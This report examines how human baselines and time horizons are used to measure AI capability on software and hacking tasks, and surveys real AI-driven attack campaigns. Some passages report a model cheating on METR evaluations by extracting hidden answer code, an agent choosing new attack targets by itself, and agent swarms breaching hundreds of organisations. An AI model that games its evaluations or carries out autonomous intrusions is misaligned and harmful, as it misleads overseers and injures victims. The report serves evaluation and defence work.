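*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes how METR makes its baselines. METR hires contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. Each contractor gets the same computer environment as an AI agent and written instructions that run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. For most tasks, the goal is to reach a target score. The contractors have never seen the code and don't know the project it belongs to.

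METR pays contractors for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. It records their screens and audio so that reviewers can catch cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. It then discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of all n times.

Suppose three contractors finish a task in 1.5, 3 and 6 hours, and a fourth gives up after 5. METR would call this a three-hour task, because the geometric mean of the three successful times is 3 hours. The ordinary mean is 3.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because it predicts models' success better. Completion times are also roughly log-normal, so a few very slow people can dominate an ordinary mean. METR estimates that using the ordinary mean would make its task lengths about 25% higher overall.

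Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a METR collection. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. They kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, which gave them timings for 76 tasks, an average of just under four per task. They estimated the lengths of the other 21.

METR timed two other groups of tasks differently. Sixty-six tasks take only seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. METR employees did these in a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR therefore rates those tasks at eight hours, which is a time limit rather than a finishing time, and uses the contractors' average score as the pass mark for models.

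Across the three groups, there were more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged about four and a half hours and made up nearly all of that time.

People spent some of those hours on things other than solving the problem. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task rated at ten minutes may therefore involve only three minutes of actual work. Contractors also spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port.

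### Failed attempts

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out failures. To measure how the chance of success on each task rises with time spent, METR would have needed far more attempts than it could practically collect. People also failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or lacking the right expertise. The pay scheme added to these failures, because contractors who were stuck could expect to earn more by guessing or giving up and starting another task.

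Lack of expertise is a better reason to exclude someone than boredom, since the baseline is supposed to describe experts. Someone who gets bored and quits after five hours still provides a censored time, which survival analysis can use. In the example of the four contractors, dividing all the hours worked by the number of successes gives 5.2 hours, while the mean for the successes alone is 3.5.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example of how much failed attempts can matter. Suppose one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, with every time in the range equally likely. With an eight-hour limit, the successful times on both tasks are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, so METR's method would rate both at about 4 hours. Without the limit, the geometric means would be 4.8 and 39 hours. Under the limit, the tasks differ only in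 their failure rates, since 78% of people finish the first in time and 7% finish the second.

The problem is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of METR's contractors succeeded. Kwa and colleagues have less confidence in their length estimates for those tasks and expect they may be too short. Using the same method as for models, they also calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the contractors, who could have worked for eight. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low, but METR collected the task times it uses under the same scheme.

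### Newcomers and maintainers

Even a careful timing applies only to the kind of person who was timed. METR tested this with a handful of real bugs and requests from one of its own software projects. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve them as the project's maintainers, who work on the code every day.

In one case, a program stopped because it couldn't find an image file. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. In another, involving a statistical calculation, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor 113. The second ratio is smaller, but it understates the difference because the contractor's solution scored only 0.25 out of 1. It still needed changes before anyone could use it, so a complete solution would have taken longer.

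AI agents did worse on these jobs than the maintainers' times predicted, but about as well as the contractors' times predicted. This makes sense because agents, like contractors, start without knowing the project. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours.

The right baseline for measuring uplift depends on who would be using the AI. Suppose a maintainer with an AI system could fix the missing-file fault in 4 minutes. That is 1.25 times as fast as her own 5 minutes without AI, but about 20 times as fast as the contractor's 81. A criminal who breaks into an unfamiliar company is in roughly the contractor's position. A dishonest employee, or a spy who has spent months inside the network, is closer to the maintainer, so using METR's times would overstate how much AI speeds up either of them.

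METR's times are too long for people who know the project, because the experts it timed lacked that context. METR also discards failed attempts, which makes the times too short. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, since context matters most for work on a particular system and failures matter most for long tasks.

### When nobody was timed

Many published task lengths don't come from human baselines. METR's first suite had baselines for 148 of its 169 tasks (88%), but 66 of those 148 take only seconds. Among the HCAST tasks, the share was 78%. METR later expanded the suite to 228 tasks, and according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 29% of them had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead.

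Cyber evaluators have timed fewer of their tasks. The UK AI Security Institute timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks. Lyptus Research, which measures how well AI models can hack, used ten professionals across 291 tasks. If one person had set the length of each task, each professional would have set about 29, and one unusually slow worker could have distorted a tenth of the results.

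Long tasks are the most likely to lack a human timing, as Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out about METR's suite in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimates used in place of timings are therefore concentrated among the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest models because those models already complete nearly all the short ones.

The most common substitute for timing experts is to ask one how long a task would take. Barry, who has analysed the time-horizon data for METR, recalls hearing that for some tasks that had been both estimated and timed, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the average time. If the errors are log-normal, that would imply a typical error of a factor of about 3.7 in either direction. One HCAST contributor distrusts the estimates for their own task because METR's data lists 18 hours for the easy version and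 10 for the hard one.

Estimates can also be biased. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, includes estimates of how long an engineer would need to fix each one after spending a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that METR's contractors took longer than these estimates, especially on the easiest problems. Such underestimates would make the weaker models' horizons too short and later progress look too fast. This may partly explain why horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified but every 143 days on METR's own tasks.

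METR also uses times from quality checks, in which someone completes each task at least once to confirm that it is possible. METR can use these times when it has no successful baseline. They are better than guesses because a person did the work. But the testers were often METR's own staff or worked under looser conditions, and a tester who knows how the task was designed may finish much sooner than a contractor.

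Hacking contests provide a third substitute, the time that the first team took to solve a problem. Cybench, a collection of contest problems, includes these times, the longest of which is about 25 hours. They come from skilled people who were trying hard to win. However, the fastest of many teams can be much faster than a typical one. If times are log-normal and one standard deviation is a factor of 2.3, the fastest of 10 teams typically takes less than a third of the usual time, and the fastest of 100 takes about an eighth.

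Contest times can also be too long, because they may include hours the team spent on other problems first. But if five people share a problem for two hours, the contest records two hours of elapsed time for up to ten hours of worker time. Without records of who did what, an evaluator can't convert elapsed time into worker time.

### How much the errors matter

In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to find out how strongly uncertainty in the human times affects the results. METR treats each task length as exact. Allowing for the small number of attempts and the tasks nobody completed made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. The effect is small because the horizons depend on many tasks, so random errors in individual lengths partly cancel.

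Errors that affect all the tasks together don't cancel. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a published 10-hour horizon could be from 4.3 to 23 hours. METR could make an error of that size just by hiring people who were faster or slower than the experts it wants to describe.

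Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. To see why, suppose that a horizon starts at h and doubles every T months, so that after d months it is

h × 2^(d/T)

If every task takes c times as long as METR estimates, the horizon becomes c × h × 2^(d/T). It is c times as long at every date, but it still doubles every T months.

A timing error that grows with task length changes the doubling time. Suppose that METR's one-minute tasks are timed correctly but its eight-hour tasks really take 16 hours. Measured progress from one minute to eight hours is about 8.9 doublings, but the true figure would be 9.9, so the real doubling time would be 10% shorter than the published one. The same error matters more over a shorter range. If two-hour tasks are timed correctly, measured progress from two hours to eight is two doublings when it should be three, so the real doubling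 time is a third shorter.

METR says that errors that grow with task length should have little effect on the long-run trend, because task lengths in its suite span a factor of about 10,000. But it also says that it could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to do so. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical contractor, and horizons would really be growing faster than METR reports. The evidence for how quickly horizons grow is thus much better than the evidence for how long any one horizon is, and an evaluator needs the latter to judge whether a model can do ten hours of expert work.

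### Tasks too long to time

Timing experts becomes very expensive as tasks get longer. Four people on a 100-hour task would need 400 hours if they all succeeded, so six such tasks would take almost as many hours as all the attempts in METR's 2025 paper. Contractors would also need a time limit far longer than eight hours, and more of them would probably give up. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

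In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People had to judge the work on some of the open-ended tasks. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. They could judge this without knowing how long a person would have needed.

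Comparing scores after a fixed number of hours, as RE-Bench does, also means that nobody has to finish the task. An evaluator can give people and models a week each on a year-long project and see who gets further. But the result covers only the first week, and whichever side is behind could take the lead later, as happened on RE-Bench.

Cotra doubts that the hours one person would need are still a good measure of difficulty once tasks take several weeks, because a team can divide up most projects that would take one person months. One of her colleagues has proposed using the calendar time a large team would need instead.

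Team time, a form of elapsed time, is suited to studying threats from well-staffed groups such as governments. But hiring whole teams for a baseline would cost even more than hiring individuals, so evaluators would probably have to estimate team times too.

### Judging a published baseline

Developers often publish too little for a reader to judge a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 tests of how well AI models understand images. Of the 49 that reported a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for participants.

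Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they had. Developers should also describe any differences between the human test and the model's. If the human result uses neither an ordinary mean nor the same statistic as the model's result, they should justify the choice, as METR would have to do for its geometric mean. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

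Someone who wants to use a baseline as a measure of time should also check the following:

1. **People per task.** A large total can hide tasks that only one person attempted. With a spread of 2.3 between people, the average of four timings is still typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5.
2. **Context.** Find out whether the participants already knew the code, network or laboratory method, and whether the people who might misuse the model would know it.
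3. **AI tools.** Contractors on RE-Bench could use AI, so their scores may be higher than people would achieve unaided. This will become harder to avoid as fewer professionals work without it.
4. **Time limit and pay.** A bonus for speed encourages people to hurry but also to guess, while an hourly wage with no bonus gives them little reason to hurry.
5. **Failures.** The report should give the success rate on each task and how long people worked before they stopped. If fewer than half succeeded, the average of the successful times is probably too low.
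6. **Type of average.** For an operation with several steps, add up the ordinary means, because geometric means will understate the total.
7. **Share timed at each length.** An overall figure of 70% is much less reassuring if it covers every ten-minute task and hardly any ten-hour ones.
8. **What the clock includes.** Reading, installing software and waiting for programs to run can take up much of a short task. Contest times may also include work on other problems.
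9. **Pass mark.** The person and the model should have to meet the same standard, including any changes needed before somebody could use the work.
10. **Sensitivity.** Recalculate the result with every human time divided by 2.3 and then multiplied by 2.3. A conclusion that changes depends on exactly whom the evaluator hired.

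## Time horizons in software and cyber tasks

Once evaluators know how long people take on each task, they can plot a model's success rate against that time. Success usually falls as tasks get longer, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level. METR uses time horizons to track AI progress on software tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Lyptus Research use them for hacking tasks.

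### From passes to a horizon

METR runs an agent on each task six times and records whether each run passed. Reviewers check for runs that passed by cheating, and METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths, once each:

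| Human task length | Passes out of 10 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 5 | even |
| 8 hours | 2 | 1 to 4 |

Each fourfold increase in length cuts the odds fourfold, so a curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly. The 50% horizon is 2 hours. For any other success rate p, METR (2026) gives this formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions:

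horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so the horizon is 30 minutes. If β were 2, it would be an hour.

Real curves can be much shallower. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.6. On such a curve, the model fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but still passes about 30% of 20-hour tasks. (Until March 2026, METR also fitted its curves with a penalty term by mistake, so its older figures changed a little when it corrected this.)

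Opus 4.5's curve is shallower than a constant failure rate would produce. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of human task length, as Ord suggested, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, or about 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. Either a failure rate that falls during a task or a mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain the shallower curve. Zhao used repeated runs in METR's public data to distinguish between these explanations and found no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. This result relies on several assumptions, including that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.

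A model with a 50% success rate usually passes some tasks consistently and fails others consistently, rather than having an even chance on each. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that in METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The model in the example would therefore tend to pass the same five two-hour tasks each time.

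An attacker who can retry easily may accept a 50% success rate, while one who would be caught after a single mistake may want 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result substantially.

### Software results

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. The best models reached about an hour in March 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, they grew less than fourfold a year.

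The estimated growth rate of time horizons depends partly on which tasks METR uses. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Most models' new horizons fell within the old margins of error, but the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR had changed the suite.

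Forecasts have changed even more. In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. After seeing Opus 4.6's result, she raised this to more than 100 hours on the kind of software task in METR's suite. METR measured 27 hours in November, which is closer to her January forecast, but that measurement used different tasks and covered only public models.

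Cheating makes some time horizons hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating runs.

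Counting cheating as failure can lengthen a time horizon. Suppose that in the invented example both passes on eight-hour tasks were cheats. Counting them as failures and refitting the curve lowers the 50% horizon from 2 hours to 1.5, but raises the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 39, even though the model did no better on any task. The 80% horizon rises because the new curve is steeper, which increases the predicted success rate on short tasks. An evaluator who publishes only one of the two horizons could therefore mislead readers about the correction's effect.

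METR's 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks that a program can grade. Developers can train models most easily on these tasks because the program can supply the feedback. Models are improving at tasks that require judgement but remain weaker at them. Newsroom America reports that they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing new AI evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

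The gap looks much larger on the everyday work of AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published on how their models handle internal tasks. He extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared the same models on both measures, the ratios were 33 and 41.

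Part of this gap could come from the comparison itself. Naam converted scores from an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than using horizons that METR had measured. Some requests from employees may also be impossible. If 15% of them are, a model has to complete 94% of the rest to reach an 80% success rate, which would shorten its horizon drastically. But the gap is more than thirtyfold, so a horizon from tidy tasks is probably still a poor guide to messy ones. The problem may be smaller for cyberattacks, since an exploit either opens the system or doesn't, but choosing a target, staying hidden and deciding what to steal are less tidy.

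### When the tasks run out

A horizon becomes unreliable when a model passes most of the longest tasks. Suppose a better model passes all the 30-minute and 2-hour tasks in the example and eight of the ten 8-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 8 hours. Its 50% horizon is longer than any of the tasks, so the estimate depends on how steeply the curve falls where there is no data. It would be about 13 hours with a β of 3, 32 hours with a β of 1, and 86 hours with Opus 4.5's shallow curve. Thirty attempts are too few to rule out any of these. If the model passed every task, the data would set no upper limit on its horizon.

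This is roughly what happened with Opus 4.6. Cotra reports that METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 passed 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably.

Evaluators now also rely on small sets of difficult tasks to test the most capable models. In September, before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) spent ten working days testing it on five tasks, including a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT contest and a test of conceptual reasoning. A handful of tasks can show how a model handles long or open-ended work, but it is too small a sample to estimate a time horizon precisely.

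### Cyber results

AISI calculates time horizons for hacking in much the same way, usually at an 80% success rate. Its tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, such as breaking into a web application. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI expected to pass 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

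AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber horizons fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 in February 2026. Few models went into the later figure, which covers the period since late 2024, but leaving out any one of them gave a result between 4.1 and 5 months. Lyptus, with a separate set of tasks, found 5.7 months. Small differences in doubling time become large over a year:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
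|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software data since late 2024, as analysed by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| METR, mostly software, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

These estimates cover different periods and success rates, so they don't show that software horizons are growing faster than cyber ones.

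Two models then did far better than AISI's trend predicted. Claude Mythos Preview passed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. Each of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a horizon would take about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to 8 hours, but Mythos Preview appeared about seven months after Sonnet 4.5. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its figures predate GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5.

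AISI can't say how long the two models' horizons are, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. Six tasks are also a small sample, and there are few human timings for them. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, the models' true horizons are shorter than the results suggest.

AISI obtained these results with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which keeps models comparable over time. AISI says that without the limit, models fail too rarely on this suite for it to fit a curve and calculate a horizon. But the resulting horizon describes an attacker who gives up after 2.5 million tokens, and a determined attacker might use many times more.

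When Lyptus reran one model's failed tasks with a larger token budget, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which suggests that a token limit can greatly reduce the measured horizon. Some of the increase may have come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget. In the invented example with a 2-hour horizon, rerunning every failure once with the same budget would raise the horizon to about 5 hours if the runs were independent. Real runs on the same task usually have the same outcome, so the second attempt probably contributed less than that. Rerunning every task with the larger budget, including those the model had passed, would separate the two effects.

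### Steps on simulated networks

A cyber time horizon comes from separate exercises, but a real intrusion requires many steps in order. AISI tests models on such sequences in simulated company networks called cyber ranges. The model starts with access to the network and must work towards a final goal. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps.

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thinks a larger budget would probably have improved the results.

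Step counts can reveal progress long before any model completes a range. Suppose that a model has the same chance q of getting through each of 32 steps, and that its first failure ends the attempt. It completes the range with probability

q^32

If q, the chance of success at each step, is 91%, the model gets through about 10 steps on average and completes the range only 5% of the time. If q is 98.4%, it averages 25 steps and completes the range 60% of the time. An evaluator who recorded only completions would see a jump from 5% to 60%, although q had risen by only about 7 percentage points. Real steps vary in difficulty, and agents can retry them, so a model may also stay stuck at one hard step for months.

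The ranges are easier to attack than most real targets because nobody defends them. They are also small. AISI is adding active defences to its tests. Until it reports those results, its completed runs show that a model can carry out a long attack, but not whether it could do so before a defender noticed.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the October 2026 study, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. It estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and let the effect of each doubling vary to fit the data.

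Tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them about 2 minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. One possible reason difficulty changes so little between 2 and 30 minutes is that METR's contractors spent time reading instructions on short tasks, which made the tasks longer for people but no harder for models.

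The bend mainly affects older models. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new method gave substantially different results, some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same. But another flat or steep stretch could appear among tasks longer than those METR has now, which a method that assumes a straight line would miss.

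In other kinds of work, the time a task takes a person is a weaker guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen and clicking. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that would take less than half an hour. Agents used more steps on longer tasks, but they also failed many short ones because the screens were hard to read or click through correctly. An attacker whose work depends on such programs could therefore get little help from a capable model, even with a ten-minute task.

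Some critics doubt that the horizon adds much to an ordinary score. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that models' plain accuracy on METR's HCAST tasks already predicts the steady growth in their horizons. It also warns that a model can gain a much longer horizon by passing a few of the longest tasks, through luck or training too closely on similar ones. The October study gives some support to the first objection. Its researchers took a general measure of each model's ability that isn't in units of time, rescaled it, and found that it matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's horizons may therefore track general ability more than task length.

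### From a horizon to a speed-up

A time horizon has two advantages over a pass rate on a fixed set of tasks. Evaluators can add longer tasks as models improve while keeping the same unit, and they can fit a trend before any model passes the tasks that concern them most. But converting a horizon into uplift requires a second calculation, and its result depends on who is using the model.

Take an expert who could do a job alone in T hours. She lets the model try once, spends c hours checking the result, and does the job herself if the model has failed. If the model succeeds with probability p, her speed-up in worker time is

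T ÷ (c + (1 − p)T)

Even if checking takes no time, this can't exceed 2 on a task at the model's 50% horizon, or 5 on a task at its 80% horizon. On METR's curve, the upper limit for any task is

1 + (h/T)^β

which grows as the horizon h grows. In practice, checking sets another limit. The table shows the speed-up on a four-hour job with β = 1:

| 50% horizon | Speed-up if checking takes 1 hour | Speed-up if checking takes 5 minutes |
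|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 40 hours | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| 400 hours | 3.8 | 33 |

A hundredfold increase in the horizon makes the expert about three times as productive as before if the work is slow to check, but about seventeen times if it is quick to check. The same trend could therefore mean far more uplift for someone testing exploits than for someone reviewing a complicated plan. An expert could do better than the table shows if failed attempts left her with useful partial work, or if she learned which jobs to keep for herself.

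Calculating elapsed time also requires the model's own running time, which a time horizon doesn't measure. RAND's retest of its hacking challenges did record how long the agent took.

The speed-up formula doesn't apply to a novice who could never do the job alone, but the time horizon becomes more useful in that case. METR's agents work without human help, so their success rates approximate what a novice could achieve by giving an agent clear instructions. The novice would still have to know what to ask for and recognise whether it had worked. A time horizon is therefore closer to a measure of new capability than of speed, even though its unit is hours.

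## What records of real attacks show about speed

Real attackers choose their own tasks rather than working on ones researchers set for a trial or benchmark. Security companies use data from victims' systems and internet sensors to reconstruct what attackers did. The measure of speed they publish most often is time-to-exploit, the interval between a software flaw becoming public and its first known use in an attack.

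### Why the average is negative

Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins, measures time-to-exploit as the number of days from when a software maker publishes a patch, an update that repairs a flaw, to when attackers first use that flaw. The figure is negative if attackers use the flaw before the patch is published. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimated an average of −7 days for 2025. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collected Mandiant's and Google's figures for earlier years.

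| Year | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The average can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. Suppose they exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch, and two others 2 and 7 days after theirs. The average is −7 days, but users of two of the three programs still had time to install the patch.

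The average can also fall without anyone working faster. Suppose attackers use zero-days 20 days before the patch and other flaws 10 days after it. If the share of zero-days rises from 40% to 60%, the average drops from −2 days to −8. The real average fell to 5 days in 2023, which Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* attributes partly to a larger share of zero-days and partly to faster use of patched flaws. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws Mandiant analysed for that year were zero-days. If the 5-day average covers all 138, attackers must have taken at least 17 days on average to use the other 41.

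For zero-days, time-to-exploit depends heavily on how quickly the maker publishes a patch. A flaw that an attacker starts using on 1 March has a time-to-exploit of −30 days if the patch comes out on 31 March, but −10 days if it comes out on 11 March. Faster patching would therefore raise the average even if attackers behaved as before.

Blake (2026), in *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds*, attributes to Microsoft a median of under 24 hours, counted from the discovery of a flaw instead of from its patch. Blake describes the end of the interval once as "weaponization" and once as "active exploitation". Weaponisation means that someone has working attack code, which may never be used in an attack, while exploitation means that someone has used it on a victim. The median isn't a usable measure of attack speed until it is clear which event ends the interval. Microsoft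 (2026), in the introduction to its annual *Digital Defense Report*, writes more loosely that AI has compressed "the security cycle from days to minutes".

### A campaign with a known start

Time-to-exploit also doesn't show when the attacker started work. GreyNoise, which runs sensors to attract and record attacks, established this for a campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages printing in schools and offices. GreyNoise's *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF* describes a probably Russian-speaking attacker who directed hundreds of AI agents, which ran on OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. PaperCut published its security advisory on 27 August 2026, and the attacker created an empty workspace four days later, on 31 August.

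| Time since the workspace was created | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 hours 55 minutes | First break-in at a real organisation |
| 6 hours 15 minutes | Full administrator control of that organisation's network |
| 17 hours 45 minutes | Mass campaign begins, with 11 organisations entered in 26 seconds |
| 18 hours 45 minutes | 78 organisations entered since the campaign began |
| 49 hours | Last recorded break-in, for a total of 395 identified organisations |

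If nobody had used these flaws earlier, their time-to-exploit would be about four days, even though the attacker needed only four hours. A faster model would hardly have shortened it, because most of the four days passed before the attacker began.

The campaign was slower overall than the 26-second figure suggests. Eleven organisations in 26 seconds is a rate of about 1,500 an hour, but the agents entered 78 in the first hour and averaged about 13 an hour over the whole campaign. One would expect a burst at the start when hundreds of agents begin at once with a prepared list of targets.

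Breaking in was also much easier than taking over. The agents entered 440 servers and collected login credentials from 280 of them, but they gained full control at only 12 organisations, taking between 5 and 144 minutes at each. The attacker didn't promptly follow up every break-in, so 12 is a lower bound on how many networks the agents could have taken over. A commercial firewall stopped at least one attempt, and GreyNoise concluded that ordinary hardening still helps against attackers with AI.

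The attacker had instructed the agents to avoid 28 countries, but 20 of the 440 servers were in those countries. A criminal who avoids certain countries for fear of the police there might prefer a slower tool that made fewer mistakes.

### Other cases

Google has described an operation with a similar preparation time. According to CyberInsider, a financially motivated attacker took under six hours to build and launch a large credential-theft campaign using a team of AI agents.

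Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in November 2025 and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. That estimate is a share of the operation, not of working hours, so it doesn't mean that the same staff could have run five to ten times as many intrusions. Nobody timed the group without AI for comparison. People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported credentials that did not work. Anthropic reported that Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, but that rate doesn't show how long a break-in took.

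Human involvement can be smaller still. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes an agent whose operator sent it one instruction and left. When its first targets looked unpromising, the agent compared other products and chose a new target. The operator's working time was close to zero, however long the agent ran.

### From a rumour to an attack

Maintainers of open-source software can normally discuss a fix for a few days before releasing it. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a proposed security fix for discussion. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that a website began receiving probes for the flaw "within about ten minutes". Probes are only attempts, and their timing alone doesn't prove that an AI agent had read the fix, because automated scanners were sending similar probes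 long before AI.

Madhavapeddy's own test is better evidence. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his agents could find the flaw when he knew only "roughly what it was about". Someone who had heard the same rumour could have attacked before the patch came out. But he is an expert on the software, so an outsider might have needed longer.

Researchers saw something similar in March with nginx, a widely used web server. According to Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026), an AI tool that monitors code changes detected the fix on the day it was published and wrote code that crashed the version without the fix. This was research rather than an attack, and crashing a server is less serious than breaking into it.

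By November, attackers had a tool of this kind. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google found a program called exploit_agent on an attacker's server. It watched popular web applications for security updates, developed attacks on the flaws those updates fixed and launched them with no person involved. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) also describes attackers using teams of agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions.

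Such a tool removes the kind of delay seen between the PaperCut advisory and the start of the attack, because an attacker no longer has to notice a patch, decide it is interesting and start working on it.

### How much of the speed comes from AI

Most of the fall in time-to-exploit happened too early for AI to be the main cause. The average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023, when even the best models could do little hacking on their own.

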